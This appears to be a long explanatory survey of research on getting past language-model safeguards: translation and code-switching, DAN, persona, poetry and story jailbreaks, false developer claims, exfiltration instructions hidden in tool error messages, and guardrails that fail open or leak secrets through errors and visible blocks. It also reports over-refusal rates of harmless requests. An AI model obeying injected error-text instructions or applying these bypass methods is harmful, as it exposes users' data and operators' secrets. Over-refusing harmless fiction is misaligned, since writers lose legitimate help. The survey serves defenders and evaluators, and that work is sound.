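If English refusals don't carry over, a company can train on refusals in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared several training mixtures. They retrained versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed, using harmful requests that each came with a refusal and an answer, to prefer the refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still got harmful answers.

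| Training data | Examples | 8B, six high-resource languages | 8B, six others | 70B, six high-resource languages | 70B, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal removed | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
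| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Standard Llama, for comparison | Unknown | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

On the 70B model, training in all 12 languages clearly worked best. In Slovenian, it cut harmful answers to 1.5%, compared with 19.8% after training in English only. On the 8B model, the full mixture left an average of 3.5% harmful answers across the 12 languages, compared with 2.5% for English only and 2.1% for the mixture without English. These averages contradict the team's claim that the full mixture gave the lowest rates on the 8B model too.

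The English mixture also has only a twelfth as many examples as the full one, so its weaker results on the 70B model may come from having less data as well as fewer languages. Surprisingly, after training on fewer than 3,000 English examples, the 8B model gave far fewer harmful answers in Latvian than the standard Llama (6.2% against 34.6%). A refusal mechanism shared across languages would help explain this result.

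The "six others" are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The paper calls them low-resource, but Aziz's team put Polish in their top group, and all six are more common online than Yoruba or Khmer, so the experiment can't show whether English-only training would protect Yoruba speakers.

The harmful-answer rates also don't measure how the training affected responses to harmless requests. The right answer to every unsafe prompt in this dataset is a refusal, so a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. The team found no general loss of performance on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But Epifantsev and colleagues found that asking for a single letter suppresses refusals by itself, so such a test is poor at detecting over-refusal.

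Over-refusal varies with language. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation*, Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at much the same rate in other languages as in English, but it refused 13% to 24% of safe ones, compared with 6.4% in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested models on harmful requests paired with harmless counterparts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 32% to 45% of the harmless requests, while Qwen3.5 27B was among the few models that resisted one set of attacks without refusing so many harmless requests.

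### A gate that reads the model's activations

Aziz and colleagues tried a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model's harm signal is present but too low in some languages, a developer can read the signal separately and set a new cut-off for each language. Their "few-shot latent gate" works like this:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language, and combine them into a set of ten directions.
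2. Train a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by their scores along these directions.
3. Adjust its cut-off with a few labelled examples in the target language.
4. When a request arrives, add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations if the classifier calls it harmful, and remove the direction if it calls it harmless.

The team measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the gate averaged 54.5 points across the six low-resource languages. Two existing methods that also alter activations scored lower with the same examples. CAST averaged 33.6 and refused too few harmful requests, while AdaSteer averaged 6.8 and refused too many harmless ones.

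Without any repair, the models refused 43.9% of harmful and 9.8% of harmless requests in these languages, a selectivity of 34.1. The gate therefore raised selectivity by about 20 points, while CAST did no better than no repair. Even with the gate, the models performed well below their usual level in English. Selectivity alone also doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests, because refusing 60% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests gives the same score as refusing 95% and 40%.

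For Qwen and Gemma, examples from high-resource languages alone improved selectivity. Llama needed examples in the target language, and a classifier adjusted for one low-resource language often worked less well on another. The gate also requires access to the model's activations, so developers who use a closed model through an API can't use it.

### Mixed languages and weaker guardrails

An attacker can translate only part of a request. This is a form of code-switching, which means mixing two or more languages in one message, as bilingual people do in conversation. Transliteration keeps the language but changes the script, so that the Russian for marigolds, "бархатцы", becomes "barkhattsy". *Minionese* tested both in 18 languages, along with ordinary translation and translationese, the stiff wording of over-literal translations. Code-switching remained effective even in the group of languages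 with the least data, possibly because the parts left in English help the model understand a request it couldn't follow in full translation. The success of transliteration depended on the script.

The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists mixed languages and transliteration among the weaknesses that developers should test for. Testing only with clean translations would miss both.

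A guardrail helps only if it can process the message. If the main model handles Swahili well and the guardrail handles it badly, an attacker can get a harmful request past the guardrail by writing it in Swahili. Ball and colleagues' proof also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, but exploiting this language gap requires no cryptography.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the developers of the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard report that PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but much of the training data is machine-translated English. The paper also cites independent tests that still found guardrails ineffective against toxic text in several languages.

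*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) describes a test of an application that looks up English documents to answer questions in five languages. The guardrail, a Qwen2.5 model with English instructions, blocked every English query it should have blocked and 96% to 98% of those in Chinese, German and Arabic, but only just over 71% of those in Swahili.

Translating each message into English before checking it, the obvious fix, made the Swahili result slightly worse in this test, at 71.3%. But the translator was also a Qwen model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the translation had made the requests less clear or the guardrail had misjudged them. A translator that handles Swahili better might give a different result.

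Weak guard models also affect the research, because many experiments use one as the judge. The *Translational Note* used a small Llama Guard model to label replies in Yoruba and Bengali. Krasnodębska's team used two guard models and settled disagreements with GPT-4o mini. The Yoruba study advises against replacing native speakers with automated judges.

### Protected text in another language

Nearly all of these experiments measured harmful answers, so their results transfer poorly to an application that has to keep a secret. A request for the garden shop's discount word isn't harmful in Welsh or in English, so a harmfulness direction has nothing to detect. Bypass rates also don't show whether models follow a confidentiality instruction less reliably when the user writes in a low-resource language.

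A customer can also write in English and ask for the assistant's instructions in French. This resembles a request for YAML more than a jailbreak, except that a search for the original words won't find the translated instructions.

There is little evidence on either version. The counts from Serpa and colleagues' agent, which tried translation first, can't show how much the change of language contributed. The privacy audit comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its researchers planted personal details in the English documents and counted how often replies contained them. The rate was highest for queries in English. Counting any fragment of four or more characters raised the figures for the other languages by at most 0.05 percentage points.

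In that application, switching language reduced disclosure, possibly because English documents are easier to copy into an English reply. The finding concerns personal details in retrieved documents, so it is weak evidence about whether switching language would expose a system prompt that the model was told to keep secret.

A translated leak may also be less useful to the attacker, depending on the secret. Instructions about tone and refunds lose little when translated into French. But the discount word would come back as "souci", which means both "marigold" and "worry", so a customer might need a few tries to find the right word at the checkout.

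## Role-play and fictional framing

A guest who asks for the campsite's gate password in German is still plainly asking for it. Role-play and fiction change who seems to be answering (the persona), what the request seems to be for (the story), or who seems to be asking (the claimed role). These are worth separating, though people often call them all role-play, because each removes a different reason to refuse.

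The table shows how someone without a booking might try each one on the campsite's assistant.

| Device | What the guest does | Cue for refusal it removes | Instruction it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Tells the assistant to play a talkative old warden | The assistant's usual role, which comes with a duty of confidentiality | Stay in character |
| Story | Asks for a scene in which a warden reads the note by the gate aloud | A person directly asking for the password | Write a convincing scene |
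| Claimed role | Says they are the developer, an auditor or a teacher training new staff | The lack of permission | Help with a legitimate job |

The added instructions are harmless in themselves, so all three are cases of competing objectives. For personas, the added instruction probably matters more than the missing cue, since Chua's team found that the model still detected the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues found that four role-play wrappers, including a military one and one about security testing, sharply reduced refusals in all four of their main models, which are small (7 to 14 billion weights).

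### "Do Anything Now"

Persona attacks spread soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, users told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In some versions, the character had points and lost a few each time it refused.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets over the course of a year. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The basic DAN prompts averaged 426 tokens, while a later group that added devices such as a fake "developer mode" averaged 934. Other groups of prompts set up a fictional world, or two characters who gave opposite answers.

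The team tested 55 of these prompts with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted, and counted a success when the model answered the question. The table shows the success rates for three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Question alone | Average with a jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
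| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the model answered many of the questions even without a jailbreak prompt. In March it answered 97% of the questions on political lobbying when asked plainly and 90% with a jailbreak prompt. The prompt's effect is clearer for illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

By November, users got past refusals more often without the jailbreak prompts than with them. Shen and colleagues suspect OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The model refused even a simple sum when they put it inside prompts that had stopped working, so it was apparently reacting to the wording of the prompts and not to the questions. If so, the safeguard is similar to the keyword rule and has the same weakness. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%.

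The published DAN prompts had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 within a year, though the role-play technique behind them lasted longer. There's little reason to expect the prompts to work unchanged on a current model.

### Personas made to order

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write one question for each of 43 forbidden categories, along with five characters who would be willing to answer it and three prompts per character. They collected three replies to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 replies per model.

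| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

Claude 2 did worst, although the slightly older Claude v1.3 had resisted nearly all of the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast would make sense if Anthropic had trained its models on role-play prompts that were already circulating and not on newly written characters.

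The 42% includes harmful answers to innocuous questions, such as how a person might spread their views, which the model answered as a propagandist. It therefore doesn't measure how often a persona gets forbidden technical help. The attack was most successful at getting models to promote xenophobia (96% across the three models), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where the character's opinions are the harmful content and the model needs no special knowledge. The team also got technical instructions, including for making drugs, but those examples came from attacks in which a person improved the prompts and continued the conversation.

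### Poems and stories

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of literary framing in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems, each ending in a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models. They also had DeepSeek R1 turn 1,200 harmful prose requests into verse and compared the two forms. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

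| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

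The comparison between prose and verse is better evidence than the 62% figure, because it uses the same requests in both forms. The paper reports no prose versions of the 20 poems behind the 62%. Each model also saw each poem only once, so one poem changes a model's score by five percentage points. The team calls these poems the "top 20" in one table, which suggests that it may have picked the ones that worked best.

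DeepSeek R1 wrote the verse, was one of the judges and was one of the models tested. Under the judging rules, a reply also counted as unsafe if it engaged cooperatively with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing usable.

Bisconti and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that the technique is universal. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe replies to the 20 poems, and Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in verse than in prose. The differences between companies are much larger than the average effect suggests. In verse, unsafe replies averaged 5% for Anthropic's models, 9% for OpenAI's and 72% for DeepSeek's. Companies can evidently defend against poetry, though the study can't show how the more resistant ones did it.

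It also doesn't separate metre from metaphor or storytelling. A follow-up from the same lab, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), relies on story alone. It pairs 40 cyberpunk tales with a request to analyse the plot using a standard scheme for folktales. The task looks like literary criticism, but a model that explains how one character guides another may set out the harmful procedure as part of the plot.

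### Claims about who is asking

A claim about the user may be true, unlike a persona, which is always pretence. Developers do test their own assistants, and security staff do need to reproduce attacks. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tests, prefaces its tasks with such claims. In one, the user claims to be a graduate student with an assignment, and in another, a security engineer checking a fix. An honest user could write the same words, so the model can't tell from them whether the claim is true.

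Simply claiming a trusted role now rarely works. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test to verify it. Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could prove knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The answers came from public information and general engineering knowledge.

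Acceptance didn't seem to give the user any new access. Qwen and Mistral replied that the user had no new privileges, and Llama still refused to give out server names and keys. This is weak evidence, because Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether access had changed instead of trying forbidden requests before and after acceptance. They also describe only one sequence of messages per model, so the results may not be typical.

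Llama then gave details of its own settings and the servers it ran on. Several didn't match the computer it was running on, so it had probably made them up to suit the conversation. An attacker who gets a secret this way can't be sure it's real.

### When a story contains something real

A novelist may want a scene in which a burglar opens a safe or a chemist poisons a rival. A model that refused every such request would be useless for crime fiction, and the fictional frame doesn't distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) makes this point with a dataset that puts the same goal in different frames and different goals in the same frame. A check that reacted to the film script or the cyberpunk setting would miss the attack when the frame changed and flag the wrong thing when only the goal changed.

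A better test is whether the text could be used outside the story. In the campsite scene, the warden has to read a password aloud, but an invented one such as "bluebell" would serve the scene just as well. If he reads the real password, "LANTERN", anyone who reads the scene can open the gate, even though the warden is fictional.

A developer can easily apply this test to a password by comparing the scene with the secret. It's much harder to apply to a poison or a piece of malware, because someone has to know whether the method would work. Some honest writers also want accurate details, since accuracy is part of the appeal of a technical thriller. In those cases, a novelist and an attacker may want the same paragraph, and nobody can tell them apart from the request alone.

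### Whether the attacker gets anything useful

Judges that only look for refusals suit role-play badly, because a villain can boast for a page about his terrible plan without including a single usable fact. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a scoring method that takes this into account:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

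A language model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The formula rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. If the villain's speech gets the lowest rating for specificity and the middle rating for convincingness, its score is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. A judge that checks only for refusals would give it 1.

To check the method, the team had five people rate 1,361 replies. Compared with these ratings, on the same scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The judge that Shah and colleagues used overstated it by 0.23, although they describe their rates as a lower bound because that judge missed about a third of the replies they had labelled harmful. Both findings can be right because Shah's team asked whether a reply contained harmful content. A sexist speech does,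 but it may not help an attacker do anything.

Translation attacks have the same problem. Yong's team reported a 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic alone, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this on GPT-4, most answers were empty or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests, scoring the responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). Only six jailbreaks scored above 0.3 on GPT-4o. One of the strongest was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, often with role-play and invented scenarios, until the target complies. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95, so a model that resists most individual jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to someone who tries many of them.

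A jailbroken model might answer poorly because it is withholding information or because the jailbreak has made it less capable. To tell which, the team tested the jailbreaks on a model without refusal training and on harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had been best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology, used eight kinds of attack to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model:

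$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct answers. The jailbroken figure covers only questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 94% of the school maths problems. PAIR cut that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave about 8% of the answers correct, while showing the model a long series of example answers barely reduced it. Larger Llama models didn't do better. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reworded the maths problems to be about dangerous topics such as bombs. PAIR got the model to answer over 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks on that model.

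Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Much of the remaining loss came from ciphers, which make the model decode the question first. For role-play and similar methods, the loss was under 10% for every model from Sonnet 4 upwards.

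The two studies tested different attacks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether better models have a lower jailbreak tax. The jailbreaks in Anthropic's study are fixed templates around the question. PAIR rewrites the text, and although Nikolić's team told it to leave the question unchanged, a rewritten prompt can confuse a model of any size. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, which lowers the tax.

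Multiple-choice questions only partly measure how much a model could help with a harmful project. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task that required acting over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. Still, developers can't assume that a strong recent model will give poor answers when role-play gets past its refusals.

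Defenders can't count on role-play to degrade the model's output much when the attacker wants protected text, because the model only has to copy it. The attacker's main risk is that the model, playing a character such as a warden, makes up a password instead of revealing the real one.

### The cost of refusing fiction

One objection to stricter refusals is that they would mostly affect people who want a story. Some safeguards have led models to refuse harmless role-play, as with GPT-3.5 in late 2023 and Claude v1.3.

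Recent models do better on the standard tests of over-refusal but still refuse many harmless prompts in newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an established test, and to between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, which is newer and harder. Both tests cover many kinds of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, so the rates for creative writing alone could be higher or lower.

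Sometimes a separate classifier blocks a request, rather than the model refusing it. On another difficult set of harmless prompts, Anthropic's input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Rewriting the system prompt to allow more fiction would have no effect on the requests the classifier blocked.

Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 requests for crime stories are disguised attacks, and that a check stops 45 of them. If the check also refuses 2.8% of the harmless requests, it turns away about 280 writers. At 45.2%, it turns away about 4,500. An assistant that writes the scene but invents the password avoids most of these refusals, except where the writer needs the detail to be real.

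## Error messages and failing safety checks

Unlike a role-play frame, which the user makes up, an error message often comes from a tool, a safety check or the application's own software, and it can get past a refusal without any help from the user. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, may follow instructions that an attacker has put in a tool's error text. If a safety check breaks, the application may send the reply unchecked. An error or a visible block can also reveal protected information by itself.

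### Instructions in a tool's error text

Agents have to act on error messages to be useful. Suppose the garden shop's assistant looks up a parcel and the courier's system returns the error "Tracking numbers have 12 digits; short ones need a leading zero." The assistant should add the zero and try again. But the courier wrote that text, and the application puts it in the model's context with everything else. Someone who has tampered with the courier's system could use the error message to instruct the assistant to do something unrelated to parcels, which would be a prompt injection.

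Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, suggest that errors are an especially good place to hide such instructions. A model that reads an error tries to recover from it, so it may treat the text as a necessary step instead of checking it. They call this implicit authority. They studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol passes on results and errors as plain text, with the same level of trust.

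They gave each of four models the role of a developer's assistant with five tools, including code search and email. In the system prompt, they told it to use its judgement when a tool failed. The attacker controlled only the search tool and used its output to instruct the agent to email a list of the user's files to an outside address. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the email or, in the few text-only replies, proposed to. For comparison, the researchers put a similar instruction in three search results that reported success.

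| Model | Instruction in a successful result | Instruction in the original error | Error messages that worked, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 9 of 39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 26 of 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 26 of 40 |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | |

Patel and Pai conclude that putting the instruction in an error triples its success rate, from 16.7% to 50%.

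### Whether the error made the difference

The tripling depends on very few trials. Two of the four models complied with the one original error message. Each model also received three successful results, so 16.7% looks like compliance in two of 12 trials. If the four cases of compliance had fallen at random among the 16 trials, at least two would have involved the error message about 24% of the time. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, complying with two of the three successful results but not with the error message.

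The wording also differed. Patel and Pai describe the instructions as identical, but the successful result printed in their appendix contains a request for different information and a different reason for sending it. The wording could therefore explain some of the difference in compliance.

They also report that the attack reached 100% on every model, but that is for the best of about 40 variants. A program produced the variants by changing features such as the type of error and the urgency of the tone, and carried the three that worked best into the next round. Each variant seems to have either worked or failed outright on a given model, so 100% means that at least one worked. They did not run a similar search for the successful results.

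The shares in the last column are more informative, although the search favoured messages derived from ones that had already worked. On Qwen3-Coder, 65% of the error messages worked, about the same as the 67% for successful results. On GPT-5.5, 23% of the error messages worked, compared with 0% of the successful results. That difference may be chance, because an attack with a 23% success rate would fail three times in a row 46% of the time. The same calculation gives 38% for Gemini and 4% for GLM-5.1, so errors look clearly more effective only on GLM-5.1.

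Patel and Pai also read the reasoning that GLM-5.1 and Gemini produced before acting. They sent each model the same text 15 times as a structured error and 15 times as plain text. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as part of the procedure in 53% of the structured-error runs and in none of the plain ones. But the reasoning they quote from the plain runs also refers to an error message, so this comparison seems to test the error's format rather than whether the tool had failed. Gemini's reasoning discussed possible data theft when it refused but not when it complied. Patel and Pai call the existence of a separate "corrective reasoning mode" speculative.

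The study is evidence that current models can follow hostile instructions in error messages. It is weaker evidence that error messages work better for this attack than other tool output. Detecting an attack did not always stop it, since GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the replies in which it complied. Qwen3-Coder dropped the user's task for 88% of the error messages, whether or not it sent the email, so a hostile error can disrupt work even if nothing is stolen.

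None of this covers the case where a customer pastes a made-up fault report into the garden shop's chat. That report arrives as the customer's own message, and the customer doesn't control any tool.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* that failed program checks can also lead coding agents to produce content they refuse when asked directly.

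### The same models inside production tools

Patel and Pai then tried the attack on two production coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Neither complied, and both identified the instruction as an attempt to exfiltrate data. The researchers don't report the number of attempts, so it's hard to say how low the attack's true success rate is.

Patel and Pai attribute the agents' resistance to two differences from the bare models. The agents had instruction files for the project and asked for the user's approval before certain commands. They also had their own search command, so when the attacker's search tool reported a fault, they used that command instead and finished the task. Patel and Pai accept that the agents might have been less resistant without this alternative. The study can't separate the two explanations, which matters for a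 developer whose agent has no alternative to its booking system.

They recommend four defences:

- Keep the technical error code separate from any explanatory text, so the agent doesn't mistake advice for fact.
- Verify that an error really came from the system it claims to come from.
- Flag words such as "send" or "delete" in error text.
- Ask the user before doing anything that an error message requests.

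Separating the error code from the text looks the most promising for simple applications. If the courier returns only "error 12", the shop's own software can look up what to do, and the model doesn't have to read anything the courier wrote. However, the assistant then can't recover from errors nobody planned for. Verifying the source doesn't help in the case Patel and Pai tested, where the attacker controls the tool the agent is supposed to trust.

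Flagging action words is another keyword rule, and it would raise many false alarms because real error messages often include instructions for programmers to run or delete something. Asking the user for approval doesn't depend on the message's wording, but people may approve requests by habit if they get too many.

### A safety check that times out

The campsite's output check normally takes 0.3 seconds, and the application waits one second for it. On a busy evening, the check takes 1.4 seconds, so when the wait ends, the application has a reply but no result from the check.

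If the application fails open, it sends the reply, so the guest gets an answer on time but also gets the gate password, LANTERN, if the model has included it. If it fails closed, it withholds the reply and apologises, even if the guest only asked when the showers open.

Suppose that the check catches a share $d$ of the replies it should block and fails to run with probability $q$. If the failures don't depend on what the reply contains, the share of forbidden replies that reaches the guest is

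$$\text{fail open: } 1 - d(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{fail closed: } (1-d)(1-q)$$

With $d = 0.95$ and a timeout on one reply in 500, failing open raises the share from 5% to about 5.2%, which hardly matters. Failing closed would avoid the increase, but at 20,000 replies a month, it would replace about 40 with apologies.

The calculation changes if someone can cause the timeouts. At $q = 1$, failing open lets everything through, however good the check is. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails*, the documentation for Acteon, a gateway that checks actions before they go ahead, warns that oversized inputs or an outage at the model's provider can have this effect. Acteon used to fail open by default and now fails closed, because people who turn on a safety check expect an action to stop if the check doesn't run. Penserai still allows for failing open where a missed action would do more harm than a missed check,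 as with an advisory check on an internal process.

### Product defaults

Other widely used products usually fail open unless the developer changes something.

The content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The service still returns its normal success code, 200, so a program that looks only at the status code can't distinguish a checked reply from an unchecked one. The developer has to look for an error inside the filter's results, which Microsoft lists as good practice. This behavior dates back to at least October 2024, when a version of the documentation titled *Content filtering* had almost the same sentence.

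Google's Model Armor screens messages to and from Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues processing the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. The first two faults should be temporary, but in a region without Model Armor, every request goes unscreened. Missing permissions and other configuration problems still produce an error if the developer has chosen to block violations.

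OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes the same default. If a check fails to run, the library reports that it found no violation and continues. OpenAI gives the example of an invalid model name, and a typo there would disable the check on every request. A setting makes the library raise an error instead. The security company Mend describes the same choice on the *Error handling* page for its own library, and Mend marks the result to show that the check didn't run.

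Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach hooks, which are small programs that run at set points, such as before the agent uses a tool. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2, and the action continues after any other error code. A Python script that crashes usually exits with code 1, so a bug in a safety script could let through the commands it was written to stop. The third-party guide claude.nagdy.me describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the action. Anthropic advises developers to use the permission system, not a hook, for anything they must always forbid.

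| Product | Default when the check fails | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Sends the reply unfiltered | Look for an error in the filter results |
| Google Model Armor | Continues unscreened | Log skipped checks |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Continues | Turn on strict mode |
| Mend Guardrails | Continues | Turn on strict mode, or check for failed runs |
| Claude Code hooks | Usually continues | Set the hook to block, or use permissions |
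| Acteon | Blocks | Choose to fail open |

OpenAI and Mend call failing open "fail-safe" and failing closed "fail-secure". The same terms describe electric door locks. In a power cut, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. A developer who doesn't know these meanings could easily take "fail-safe" to mean the stricter setting.

Failing open is also different from detecting a violation without acting on it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* page says its library blocks detected violations by default. Mend's *Enforcement* page says its library returns the finding but doesn't stop the request unless the developer changes a setting. Guardrails AI's library of checks also continues by default, after logging the violation. A developer using Mend's library could make the application stop when a check fails to run and still let through every violation the working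 checks detect.

### Telling a clean result from a missing one

A developer can also misread the records of a filter that fails open. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that a reply that comes back without a block doesn't prove that any screening took place. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks, the filter blocks 80, and the other 20 get through. If the filter screened all 20 and missed them, its detection rate is 80%. If timeouts kept it from screening 15 of them, it blocked 80 of the 85 it screened, or 94%, and the developer needs to fix the timeouts before retraining the filter.

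The number of blocks can look normal during an attack. If the filter usually blocks 50 messages an hour and an attacker gets 30 more past it by causing timeouts, blocks stay at 50 while errors rise by 30. Penserai therefore recommends that operators treat a rise in errors as the main warning sign, ahead of a change in the share of blocked actions.

### Error messages that contain the secret

A safety check that fails closed produces a message that can leak information. When Acteon blocks an action because its check is unavailable, the stated reason includes the underlying error. Such details help developers find the fault, which is why Guardrails AI's exception messages also pass on the underlying error.

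A developer needs that detail, but a guest at the campsite shouldn't see it. Suppose the booking lookup crashes and its error lists the settings it was using, including the database password. If the application displays the raw error, the guest gets the password without the model doing anything. If the application puts the error in the model's context instead, the model may include the password when a guest asks what went wrong. The confidentiality instruction covers the gate password, and the output rule checks for "lantern", so neither covers the database password.

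A check meant to block personal data can leak it through its own error message. In an example from Guardrails AI, a check detects a name and email address in some text, and its error message quotes the whole text, including both. This does no harm in a developer's terminal, but a live application that shows errors to users would reveal the data the check was meant to block.

The usual remedy is to show the user a short apology with a reference number and keep the details in a log. Deciding what the model should see is harder. Replacing the full error with "lookup failed" prevents an agent from leaking the database password, but also from finding out that the tracking number needs a leading zero.

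### What a visible block tells an attacker

Even if an apology gives no details, the guest learns that the rule blocked something. If the campsite's rule blocks every reply that contains the password, a guest can test a guess by getting the assistant to write the word and seeing whether the reply arrives. Guessing is much more efficient if one reply can contain many words, because the guest then learns from a single reply whether the password is among them.

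Suppose the guest knows the password is one of 10,000 common words. Each test can cover half of the words still in question, and the result removes the other half. Thirteen answers aren't quite enough, but 14 are:

$$2^{13} = 8{,}192 < 10{,}000 < 16{,}384 = 2^{14}$$

This search requires replies of 5,000 words. If a reply can hold only 100, the guest may need 99 tests to find the right group and seven more to find the word within it. That would be tedious by hand but easy for a program, unless the application limits how often one person can trigger a block. The search also requires that the assistant write the words it is asked for and that the rule react to nothing else. If a classifier sometimes blocked harmless lists, the guest would have to repeat tests.

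A random code resists this much better. There are about 2.2 billion codes with six letters or digits, such as "QV7TK2". In theory, 32 yes-or-no answers could identify one, but the guest would need replies containing about a billion codes. At 100 codes per reply, finding the right one would take about 11 million tests on average. The rule also has to match only the complete code, because if it blocked pieces too, the guest could find the code one piece at a time.

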